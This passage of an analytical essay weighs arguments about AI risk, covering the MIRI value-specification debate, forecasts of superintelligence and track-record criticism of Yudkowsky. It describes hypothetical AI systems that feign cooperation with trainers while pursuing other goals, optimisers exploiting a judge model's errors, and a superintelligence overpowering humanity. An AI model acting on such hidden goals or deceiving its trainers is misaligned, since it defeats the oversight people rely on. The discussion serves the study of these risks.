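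Yudkowsky says the parable showed how much information has to go into U. He thinks that it is hard to get even one bit into an AI's preferences reliably, and that a target with a lot of hidden detail makes this harder and more dangerous. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but can't be built for other reasons.

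Bensinger expects AIs to learn to understand human values much more easily than to care about them, because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about psychology will probably reason badly about astrophysics too, so training on almost any difficult subject tends to correct this, but an AI that is indifferent to human welfare can be just as good at astrophysics as one that isn't. The commenter 1a3orn objected that this depends on what developers reward. If half of the training examples test for decent conduct, bad conduct is penalized as much as factual error. Current developers do train for conduct, so 1a3orn is right that training isn't limited to correcting beliefs. Bensinger replied that training still can't distinguish an AI with the intended goal from one that acts as intended because it believes doing so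 will serve some other goal.

Soares remembers the old argument as Yudkowsky does. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Soares says that people assumed an AI could read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they meant by value, and that the hard part was making it care. He accepts that one possible reason for pessimism, that humanity would be completely foreign to the AI, doesn't apply to language models, but he doesn't recall anybody relying on that reason.

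In the comments on the essay, Soares also raised a different objection, about the quality of V. He argued that answering moral dilemmas sensibly is not the same as describing a future that would still be good if a superintelligence pursued the description to its limit. Barnett thinks this standard is higher than the one Yudkowsky set in 2007, when he wrote as though the missing information was in the wisher's own head.

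### What the old texts support

The parable partly supports both sides. The Outcome Pump has no wishes of its own and does exactly what its owner entered, and the disaster happens because he entered the wrong thing. That is a failure of specification in Barnett's sense. The remark about a finite description of a person's judgements also fits Barnett's standard, since those are the judgements of an ordinary person.

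In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky pointed out that the device isn't an AI, and said he would have used an AI as his example if he had been writing about what AIs can't do. He is right that the device's ignorance of English is part of the set-up, not a prediction. Near the end of the essay, he also said that a safe genie must share the wisher's values, which takes more than being able to state them. He warned that a more intelligent genie would find methods that neither he nor the reader would think of, just as a chimpanzee wouldn't think of a nuclear weapon. Soares's demand for a description that survives extreme optimisation is therefore not new.

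Other writers did use the Outcome Pump as a picture of AI. In *Value is complex and fragile*, part of a 2012 introduction to the subject, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that an Outcome Pump is a more accurate image of an advanced AI than a super-butler is. A mind that did not evolve with us "wouldn't know what not to do", so a request for a cake would have to exclude squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas. This comes close to the claim that Barnett is careful not to attribute to MIRI. Rational Animations' *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023), a film of the parable released eight days before Barnett's essay, presented it as a lesson in how hard it is to specify our values to a powerful optimiser. Critics therefore had good reason to think the parable was about specification.

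Earlier evidence also supports the defenders. A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* described Yudkowsky's view that an AI programmed to make humans happy would put everyone on a dopamine drip. In this view, the AI would understand perfectly well that its programmers hadn't wanted this, but it wouldn't care.

In his September 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, Bensinger answered people who thought that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know what its makers meant, and would therefore be safe. He granted that it would know but denied that it would be safe. The distinction between understanding values and having them was in print almost ten years before GPT-4, so nobody invented it afterwards to rescue the theory.

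But Bensinger's reason for expecting the genie not to care helps Barnett. The genie cares about the utility function its programmers gave it, but not about what they meant by it, and Barnett reads the slogan this way. Bensinger's programmers can't simply tell the AI to become friendly once it is wise enough, because they must write that instruction into an early program, the "seed", that doesn't yet know what friendliness means. A language model does know, in the sense that it can apply the word sensibly, and developers have it now, long before any superintelligence.

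Bensinger went further in two places. He thought that programming an AI to fully understand "Be Friendly!" looked at least as difficult as programming friendliness into it directly. He also thought it hard to set up training that rewards a machine for increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas. The words "fully" and "correct" make these claims harder to refute, but developers have since come fairly close to doing both, at least by the standards of the people who rate the answers. Language models count more clearly against these two remarks than against anything else a MIRI writer published. But in the same essay, he warned that an AI that understands its orders may still carry them out in dangerous ways.

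MIRI's technical agenda, as Barnett quotes it, contains both difficulties. It warns that a system able to work out the intended goals will not pursue them unless somebody builds it to. In the next paragraph, it rejects writing human intentions out by hand and proposes that machines learn them from examples, much as they learn to recognise cats. So MIRI had not overlooked the general kind of solution that Barnett has in mind.

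The texts probably treat specifying values and instilling them as one difficulty because of an expectation that machines would learn to understand language only on the verge of superintelligence. When someone remarked that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, Yudkowsky replied "Well said". On that timeline, developers would have to settle a machine's goals before any machine could help describe them, so specifying values and instilling them would be almost the same job. Bensinger has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted language ability as good as GPT-3's or GPT-4's so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI.

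### A language model as the judge

Suppose developers have a language model, J, that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. They train another model, A, to produce plans whose results J will rate highly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback already works much like this.

In the burning building, A might generate a plan to ignite the gas main. J processes a description of the result, identifies that the mother would be dead and gives it a very low rating. It does the same for the fall from the window, so the developers don't have to list exceptions. This solves the problem as the parable states it, because the instruction only has to refer to J's judgement of what is good.

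Bensinger objected that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Another commenter replied that a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of A's own reasoning and assess each decision as it comes up. This is a good reply because a judge that can answer millions of questions quickly allows forms of training that phone calls to strangers would not.

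J will still make mistakes, and how much they matter depends on how hard A searches. Imagine that one plan in 10,000 is terrible but gets a higher rating from J than any good plan does. One such plan might let the mother die and use an imitation of her voice to reassure her son by telephone. If A picks a single plan at random, the chance of a disaster of this kind is 0.01%. If it generates n plans independently and chooses the one with the highest rating, the chance is

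1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

This comes to about 1% for a hundred plans, 63% for ten thousand and 99.995% for a hundred thousand. A judge with a hundredth of the error rate could withstand about a hundred times as much search. These figures are invented, and developers could add other checks. But a judge that is good enough for a chatbot can still be unsafe as the target of a much more powerful optimiser.

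Even a perfect J would not determine what A wants. Training rewards A for plans that J rates highly, and A could produce such plans because it wants good outcomes, high ratings, or something unrelated that it can pursue better by cooperating for now. Bensinger gives the example of an AI whose developers want it to fill the universe with diamonds. If the AI actually wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that making diamonds is the best way to get the chance, training will reward it exactly as it would an AI that wants diamonds.

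One commenter explained why a language model's knowledge of human values may not be enough here, even though a system that already has the concept needs only a pointer to it. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that every extra bit in a goal's description halves its probability. If pointing to human values inside A's picture of the world takes 20 bits and pointing to high ratings takes 12, then A is 2⁸, or 256, times as likely to end up with high ratings as its goal. A better picture of the world might shorten the descriptions to 15 bits and 7, but the ratio would still be 256. To help, a change would have to make human values easier to point to than the rival goals, and good moral judgement in J is not evidence of that.

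None of this shows that current models merely predict human preferences without having any. Another participant asked how anyone could know this about GPT-4 when researchers understand so little about what, if anything, motivates it. Training on feedback changes a model's conduct, which is some evidence that it also changes whatever produces that conduct. Defenders who are sure that a language model is only playing a part claim to know its inner workings, though they say elsewhere that nobody does.

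### False, ambiguous or misread

Whether GPT-4 has refuted a premise depends on what the earlier writers meant when they called it hard to specify human values. Their texts allow at least four claims:

- *A superintelligence would not understand human values.* Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger did not believe this, and critics who attribute it to them have misread them, although Muehlhauser's cake makes the mistake easy to forgive.
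- *Nobody can write human values out by hand.* This still looks true. Developers got around the problem by training models on human writing.
- *Developers will not have a usable judge of outcomes, about as good as an ordinary person, before superintelligence arrives.* The parable and Bensinger's argument about the seed both draw force from this assumption, and it has turned out to be false or very nearly so.
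- *It is hard to make a powerful AI act on human values.* GPT-4's moral judgements leave this almost untouched, and its generally good conduct is only modest evidence against it.

The premise was therefore ambiguous, and one of its meanings was wrong. The current argument does not include that meaning among its five premises. It needs only the claim that training does not reliably produce the intended goals. Barnett has removed one of the reasons people used to give for expecting training to fail, so that claim now has to rest on the other reasons.

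How much this should raise someone's hopes depends on how hard they think the rest of the problem is. Let s be the chance that developers obtain a good enough specification, and m the chance that, once they have it, they can make a superintelligence act on it. Success requires both, so its probability is s × m. Someone who thought s was 50% and m was 80%, and now raises s to 90%, should go from a 40% chance of success to 72%. With m at 10%, the same change takes them from 5% to 9%. Soares has said that the "lion's share" of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, so he can accept everything Barnett says about GPT-4 and remain very pessimistic. But his *Fantasia* talk suggests that he counted specification as a difficulty, and if he did, he can't reasonably treat it as no news at all.

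Yudkowsky believes that m has meanwhile fallen. He considers the arrival of AI through deep learning a huge reason for pessimism, because the networks are so opaque. He sees a small reason for hope in the central role of language models, since developers might be able to make readable sentences an essential part of an AI's thinking. If opacity cut m from 10% to 5%, then even with s at 90% the chance of success would be 4.5%, slightly lower than before GPT-4.

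## Predicting an outcome without predicting the route to it

People can sometimes predict where a process will end without knowing how it will get there. Yudkowsky and Soares open their book with this idea and divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls. If the danger of superintelligence is an easy call, they could have failed to foresee language models and still be right about the outcome.

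### Easy calls and hard calls

Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes the two main examples from the book's introduction. Nobody knows which theories or whims will guide someone who buys a lottery ticket, or which numbers will come up, but this uncertainty supports a strong prediction that the ticket will lose. Similarly, nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it goes into a glass of hot water, but the cube will melt. In such cases, according to the book, "we know where almost all paths lead".

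Yudkowsky and Soares think it is an easy call that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence soon. They class as hard calls when it will arrive, the technical route to it, and the method it would use to defeat humanity. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a supplement to their book, describes how badly forecasters have done with dates. In 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. A year later its estimate was 2037, and a year after that it was 2033. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Math Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year.

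Adler's example is Stockfish, a chess program that will beat you even though you can't predict its moves. Yudkowsky's much older essay *Belief in Intelligence* has Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any position he would guess the same move for either man. His belief that Kasparov is better only makes him give more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won. In the same essay, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he expects to arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town.

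### What the forecaster has to know

Yudkowsky says he must know that the driver, his friend, wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. A commenter on the essay adds that our confidence in Kasparov comes from his record. We know almost nothing about how he wins, but he has beaten ordinary masters so often that we expect him to do it again.

Whether a lottery ticket loses or an ice cube melts doesn't depend on anyone's goals. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible combinations, and a fair draw makes them all equally likely. Thermodynamics, which physicists have tested very thoroughly, predicts when an ice cube will melt completely and when it won't. For example, a 20-gram cube dropped into two grams of nearly boiling water would lose only about a tenth of its mass.

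It is therefore possible to predict an outcome without predicting the route if a tested theory implies, or a long record of similar cases shows, that nearly all routes lead to that outcome. Such a forecast can still be wrong. Quirk searched Yudkowsky and Soares's book for easy calls and found one from 1972, that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her plane crashed. She survived, and the book's last chapter mentions her as a reason for hope.

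Counting possibilities can't replace a theory, because the result depends on how one divides them up. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, written during his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described an Australian who put his chance of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty because "either I win or I don't." The man had counted two descriptions of the outcome when he should have counted the millions of possible combinations.

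Yudkowsky then argued that an AI which improves itself explosively would probably go from below human level to far above it in less than a week or more than a century. He reasoned that it would need fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential operations or more than 10¹⁹, because the range between is narrow on a scale of powers of ten. At two billion operations a second, those limits are about six days and 160 years. Spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years instead gives about a 0.002% chance of less than a week and a nearly 10% chance of between a week and a century. Only the choice of scale made a week look likely, though Yudkowsky called his version of the argument "pretty naive" and offered it as an illustration.

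### Two forecasts about nuclear weapons

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to predict nuclear chain reactions correctly and who in 1939 wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons. He was right about the outcome, though he could not have told the government the steps towards it or that the first weapon would be ready to test in six years.

Szilard, however, knew the mechanism, so he is an imperfect model for AI risk writers. A closer parallel is another easy call on Quirk's list, the prediction that a superintelligence could work out how carefully chosen proteins fold. The book dates this prediction to 2006. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of very many proteins. It is a neural network, the kind of system Yudkowsky doubted, and it is far from a superintelligence. The unexpected route only meant that predicting protein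 folding took less intelligence than the forecast had allowed for.

That was a forecast about what is possible. *Book Review*, a long commentary that largely agrees with the book, quotes the general rule behind it: if the laws of physics appear to permit something, expect that someone will eventually do it. The rule supports the premise that people will build superintelligence, but it doesn't help predict what a superintelligence would want.

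Quirk's review notes that people who thought nuclear war would destroy everything within decades turned out to be wrong. They too could have said that they didn't know which crisis would start the war, only that so many crises led to it. According to the review, they were right about the danger but wrong about "humanity's ability to decide not to die". People could see the outcome coming and avoided it, which molecules in a glass of water can't do.

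This comparison only partly applies to Yudkowsky and Soares because their forecast is conditional. They say what will happen *if* somebody builds superintelligence, and they hope that nobody will. The corresponding nuclear forecast, that a full-scale war would be a catastrophe, has not failed. But developers who saw trouble in one system might be able to change how they trained the next, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that such corrections would nearly always fail.

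### Whether the AI case has a theory or a record

The book's easy call combines two predictions. One is that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, which resembles the prediction about Stockfish. The other is that its goals would not be the ones its developers intended, which is more like the prediction about the lottery ticket.

The prediction about winning has some precedent. Machines beat people at chess, and the book compares humanity's position to that of the Aztecs facing guns. Grace and Collier doubt that the wider world is enough like chess for cleverness to decide the outcome. We know the goal of the chess engine Stockfish but not what a superintelligence's goal would be, so the comparison with chess also needs the premise that power is useful for nearly any goal.

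The prediction about goals is weaker. Surely far more possible goals would be bad for people than good, but training doesn't pick a goal at random. Predicting which goals training usually produces requires a theory of training, and Yudkowsky and Soares insist that nobody has one. In *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI when they don't even understand intelligence?*, they answer that the field has progressed without much understanding. Adler contrasts AI with nuclear engineering, where engineers know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction runs out of control. AI has only what the book calls "folk theories" about when a system will behave dangerously.

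Not knowing what goals training will produce is a good reason not to build a superintelligence, but it doesn't make the outcome easy to predict. We can confidently predict that a given lottery ticket will lose because we know how many tickets there are and that the draw is fair. We have no comparable knowledge about the goals that training produces. Past cases don't provide it, since they consist of evolution, which is a single case, and many trained models that were not superintelligent. Writing in Lawfare, Kraus calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system.

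Some of Yudkowsky's readers made a related complaint in 2008. One commenter under *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* said that Yudkowsky kept arguing that an intelligence explosion was possible and then implied he had proved it inevitable. Even a long list of ways to reach an outcome doesn't show that there are few ways to reach a different one.

In the same comments, Yudkowsky made a bet that gives an unusually precise measure of his confidence. A reader called Unknown predicted that someone would design a superintelligent AI without attention to its safety, and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky offered to take $10 immediately and pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if this happened. Ignoring interest, he could expect to profit only if he thought the chance of Unknown's scenario was below 1%. Unknown sent the money. Nobody has built a superintelligence since, so the bet is still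 open and isn't evidence for either side.

Quirk likes the distinction between easy and hard calls but objects that the physics examples make the prediction sound as certain as a natural law. *Book Review* would insert "probably" before "dies" in the book's title. That seems closer to what the evidence supports, but even "probably" needs an argument about training, which the lottery and ice cube examples don't supply. Quirk adds that it hardly matters for policy whether the chance is 10%, 50% or 90%, because nobody should build superintelligence at any of those odds. One can accept this and still think a change from 90% to 10% would be a very large correction to the theory.

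### Weighing the routes

If the AI case is an ordinary probabilistic forecast, how much the surprise about language models should change it depends on the risk on each route, weighted by that route's probability. Consider two hypothetical forecasters in 2008, A and B, who agree on how likely each route is but disagree on how dangerous each would be. All the numbers are invented.

| Route | Probability of the route | Chance of catastrophe, A | Chance of catastrophe, B |
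|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed AI | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Brain emulation | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Anything else, including language models | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| **Overall risk** | | **0.70** | **0.75** |

The sum is 0.42 + 0.21 + 0.07 = 0.70 for A and 0.48 + 0.24 + 0.03 = 0.75 for B. If both learn for certain that superintelligence will be a language model, A's estimate of the risk stays at 0.70, but B's drops to 0.30. Yet both made the same bad forecast of the route, giving the true one at most one chance in ten. If B had put the risk from the unlisted routes at 0.95, higher than for the others, the same news would have raised B's estimate from about 0.82 to 0.95.

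The dispute is therefore about whether the chance of catastrophe depends on the route. Swapping one kind of machine for another in the argument suggests that it does, at least for the premise about training.

A's 0.7 in the last row is an average over machines that A had not imagined, because A could not have estimated the risk of language models in particular without having thought of them. Once one of these machines appears, A has to examine it and make a new estimate. The new estimate may also be 0.7, but A has to show that the reasons for the old one apply to the new machine.

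### Whether language models are the last stage

Nobody has yet confirmed the third route. Companies have approached general AI through language models, but superintelligence may turn out to be something other than a language model. Yudkowsky and Soares leave the question open in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, another of the book's supplements. They observe that people used to say language models could think only in a single pass, but models now produce long chains of reasoning and review them. They discuss language models because that is the AI approach that currently works.

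B can take this uncertainty into account. If w is the probability that the first superintelligence will be a language model, and every other route has a risk of 0.8, then B's overall estimate is

0.3w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.5w

The estimate is 0.55 at w = 0.5 and 0.35 at w = 0.9. If language models prove to be a dead end, w is zero and the estimate rises to 0.8, slightly above where B started.

Byrnes puts w close to zero. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help, whatever developers add to them. He thinks they lack a fairly simple core of intelligence. His evidence is the human cortex, a learning algorithm that nobody can yet reproduce. He guesses that a machine with this core could learn to human level on something like one consumer gaming chip, and that getting from the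 first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of research. He acknowledges that he could be wrong about language models.

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe is insufficient even for human-level AI. Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to add features such as better memory and the ability to keep learning after deployment, which they count as evolutions of the current approach. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as a completely new architecture, and consider those almost impossible to predict. The two statements therefore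 conflict less than they seem to, since someone who expects many evolutions but no paradigm shift would belong to both majorities.

Scott Alexander thinks that even a real shift would change forecasts little. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In its simplest form, the chance that it lasts more than another t years is T/(T + t). The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, so the wait for an equally important advance had lasted nine years. The formula then gives a 25% chance of such an advance within three more years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years.

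The result depends on which past discoveries count as comparable, and Alexander chose his list in hindsight. He also expects companies to try new paradigms only when language models stop improving. They would then apply the computing power they already have, so progress would resume roughly where it stopped. Byrnes expects a sudden jump instead.

Alexander is answering people who say AI risk can wait because a new paradigm is far off. His argument is about when superintelligence will arrive, whereas A and B disagree about what it will do. A new paradigm could arrive on his schedule and be much more or much less dangerous than a language model. Byrnes expects a new paradigm in "probably 5–25 years" and thinks it will be far harder to align.

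### What follows in each case

If the first superintelligence is a language model, early forecasts of the route to superintelligence will have been wrong about the final machine as well as the stages before it. Arguments about hand-written goals won't apply to it, and evidence from language models will be much more relevant. But the mix of methods used to train language models is changing. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later training stages, often reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as text prediction, or more. If current models are fairly safe because they imitate people, as Byrnes believes, a risk estimate made for the models of 2023 may not hold for their successors.

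If the AI that the risk arguments are about turns out not to be a language model, critics will have a smaller failure to point to. AI risk writers will still have failed to foresee an important stage on the way, but the decent behaviour of language models will be weak evidence about how that AI will behave. This would not in itself vindicate the early forecasts. A brain-like AI that grew out of a separate discovery would be rather like what Yudkowsky once expected, but a design that nobody had described would be a second surprise.

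A middle case, which may be the most likely, is a large trained network that is not a language model. Alexander thinks general AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their detailed picture of disaster comes from the use of gradient descent, which finds solutions that no engineer chose. Their reason for worry would apply to any network trained this way, whether or not it had learned from human writing. Collier's hope depends on the human writing, so a network that learned mainly from rewards would remove much of her reason for hope.

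## Inferring unreliable reasoning from a missed forecast

Critics can treat Yudkowsky's early doubts about neural networks as evidence that his reasoning is unreliable, without claiming that language models are safer than the machines he had in mind. Similarly, if an accountant adds up one column wrongly, you have a reason to check the next one, even if the columns have no figures in common.

This is the track-record argument, which infers from a failed forecast that the same person's or method's other conclusions deserve less trust. Applied to AI risk, it needs three premises:

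1. The method that produced the route forecast also produced the conclusion about risk.
2. A reliable method would probably have done better on the route.
3. The conclusion about risk rests on judgement that readers cannot check for themselves.

Each premise of this inference is open to objection. Predicting which technique engineers will use is a different task from predicting what a superintelligence would do. Very few people foresaw language models, so most good reasoners may have missed them too. And writers on AI risk have published their arguments at length, so readers can assess those arguments without relying on the writers' reliability.

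### Garfinkel's six examples

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) is a detailed version of the argument. Yudkowsky had recently published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treats human extinction by AI as almost certain, and Garfinkel thought many people were adopting this view out of respect for Yudkowsky. Garfinkel argues only that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He also thinks the risk deserves extremely serious attention, and put it at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage this century.

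Two of his six examples are forecasts that plainly failed. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he was virtually certain that people would misuse it on a scale that could destroy the planet. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

In another example, from the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said he tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team finds some deep new insights and writes an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and recent AI has needed enormous amounts of both.

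The remaining examples are about how Yudkowsky handled arguments and mistakes. According to Garfinkel, he treated the early case for AI risk as close to decisive when it still had important gaps. He relied on "coherence arguments" for the claim that an agent must act as if it maximised a utility function to avoid self-defeating choices. Later critics think these arguments imply little about real AI systems. Yudkowsky also never seemed to take his mixed record into account in public.

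Garfinkel doesn't list the failure to foresee language models as an example, though the basement scenario comes close. He also thinks Yudkowsky has a more specific fault than unreliability, which is a tendency to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence. Someone who agrees should move Yudkowsky's probabilities towards the middle, but has no reason to believe the opposite of what he says.

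Garfinkel called the examples in his list "cherry-picked", said that a fuller survey would surely make a better impression, and gave himself about a 50% chance of eventually wanting to correct something. After a long discussion in the comments, he wrote that he should have either defended his claim about deference properly or dropped it, and that he might remove the example about coherence arguments.

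One commenter objected that the two clearest failures both date from the very beginning of Yudkowsky's career, and Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel defended using old examples, arguing that we can judge old forecasts most clearly. Both points are fair. By the time anyone can score a long-range forecast, the person who made it may reason differently.

### Whether one method produced both conclusions

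Yudkowsky's doubts about neural networks were a judgement about engineering. The claim that power is useful for almost any goal is an argument about goals, and its soundness doesn't depend on what he thought of neural networks. His failure to foresee language models therefore doesn't discredit this part of the case for AI risk.

Other parts share their reasoning with the failed forecasts. Garfinkel says the classic presentations often began by arguing for a very fast take-off (the jump from modest AI to overwhelming AI) and built the rest of the case on it. The basement scenario is therefore both a forecast of how AI would arrive and a reason to expect catastrophe, since a sudden jump would leave no time to correct mistakes. He says many people in the field have since moved away from sudden take-off, although others dispute that there is anything like a consensus.

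Yudkowsky supported the basement scenario by pointing out that a human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, and that a small improvement in brain architecture seems to separate people from chimpanzees. Garfinkel accepts that the genome may show that a mind needs relatively little code. But such a program might still need vast computing power to learn anything, in which case a small team in a basement could not have run it. Yudkowsky had drawn a detailed forecast from a few abstract considerations. Anyone who thinks the present confidence about what training produces has a similar basis can reasonably count the failed forecast against it.

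### How many other people were surprised

Whether a reliable method would have done better is partly an empirical question, and there is considerable evidence that language models surprised most people who made forecasts about them. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper collected much of it in 2023 for the blog Planned Obsolescence. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best scores AI systems would reach by June 2022. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, they expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57%, and it reached 68%. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50%.

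Steinhardt's own prediction for MATH was even lower, and he believes most of his colleagues expected still less. The contest software may have made the forecasts look a little too confident, because it limited how widely people could spread their probabilities. One forecaster raised this in the comments under *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's report on the results, but thought the MATH result would very probably have been above his own 95th percentile anyway.

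A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 people, some of them experts in a relevant field and others superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the AI progress that then took place:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
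| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

AI experts surveyed in mid-2022 expected it to be years before an AI could write a high-school history essay or beat an expert at answering easily googled questions. According to Cotra and Piper, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in late 2023 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey from 2022. In the six years before the 2022 survey, that date had moved by only one year.

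These dates are not robust. A question about automating all *occupations* instead of all *tasks* produced a date of 2116, and the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved by only one year on average. But the direction of the change suggests that the events of 2022 and 2023 surprised many researchers.

Many researchers also doubted scaling, the strategy of making existing kinds of models larger and training them on more data. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 language technology researchers in spring 2022. A large majority rejected the claim that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field, a claim so strong that they may yet prove right. A narrow majority also saw recent large models as significant progress towards general AI.

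All of this evidence is from well after 2008, and most of it concerns how fast language models would improve, whereas Yudkowsky had doubted that large trained networks would lead to general intelligence at all. Still, if forecasters who could already use GPT-3 underestimated what its successors would do a year later, it must have been very hard to see any of this coming in 2008, and his doubts about neural networks were ordinary. But other experts' underestimates of language models don't excuse his forecasts of nanotechnology by 2010 and a superhuman AI built by his own team, which erred in the opposite direction by expecting too much too soon.

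Perhaps no method is reliable for questions of this kind. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports an earlier survey of AI experts, describes individual breakthroughs as unpredictable, although long-term progress in many technologies has been impressively regular. In the 2022 tournament, the typical individual did no better than two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. But a forecaster who can't foresee breakthroughs can still admit it, and so avoid committing heavily to any one route. Garfinkel's complaint about overconfidence therefore still holds, even though everyone else was surprised too.

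### The people who predicted well

Some people made better forecasts, including Hassabis on deep learning and Amodei on scaling, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in his 2021 exchange with Christiano. If good judgement helped them, their success supports the premise that a reliable method would have done better. But two successes among thousands of researchers might also be due to luck, or to working closely enough with the technology to see what it could do.

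In the same exchange, Yudkowsky claimed that he had done better than Hanson in their debate, and that early on he had judged the importance of general AI better than the early effective altruists who didn't follow him. Garfinkel partly agrees about Hanson, who had praised Cyc, a project that tried to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand and now looks like a dead end.

A critic in the comments rejected Yudkowsky's list of successes because nobody had stated probabilities in advance, writing "Log score or it didn't happen." A defender then complained that this critic had welcomed Garfinkel's list of failures, which is just as informal. The defender was right to ask for one standard. If informal predictions count, readers should weigh Yudkowsky's successes along with his failures; otherwise, he has hardly any track record, good or bad.

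Anyone who trusts Yudkowsky less because of his track record also has to decide whom to trust instead. Amodei is an obvious candidate, since he was right about scaling, but he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique and evidently thought there was a danger to guard against. Shifting trust from Yudkowsky to Amodei is a reason to be less certain of doom, but not much of a reason to stop worrying.

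### How much a miss should lower trust

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on whether reliable reasoners would also have missed. Let R be the proposition that someone reasons reliably about AI, and M the observation that they missed language models. Then

P(R | M) = P(M | R) P(R) / [P(M | R) P(R) + P(M | not R) P(not R)]

Suppose a reader starts with a trust of 0.5, so that P(R) = 0.5. The reader also gives the person's conclusion about risk a probability of 0.8 if the person is reliable and 0.1 if not, which makes 0.45 overall. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a miss by a reliable reasoner divided by the probability of a miss by an unreliable one. All of these numbers are invented:

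| | Nearly everyone misses | Reliable reasoners usually succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a reliable reasoner misses | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance that an unreliable reasoner misses | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Trust after the miss | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the conclusion after the miss | 0.42 | 0.28 |

A missed forecast lowers the conclusion's probability by only three percentage points if nearly everyone misses, but by about seventeen if reliable reasoners usually succeed, because trust in the reasoner then falls by half. The evidence on expert surprise suggests that the doubts about neural networks belong in the left-hand column. The basement scenario fits the right-hand column better, since a careful forecaster would have been less sure of it.

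In the left-hand column, correct predictions are much more informative than misses. A reliable reasoner succeeds there with probability 0.2 and an unreliable one with probability 0.05, so a success is four times as likely from a reliable reasoner and raises trust from 0.5 to 0.8. If the forecasts are independent, about eight misses would cancel that increase. It therefore matters that Garfinkel chose only failures. Six independent misses on questions this hard would lower trust from 0.5 to 0.26, but a single success that he left out would raise it to 0.59.

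### The price of entry

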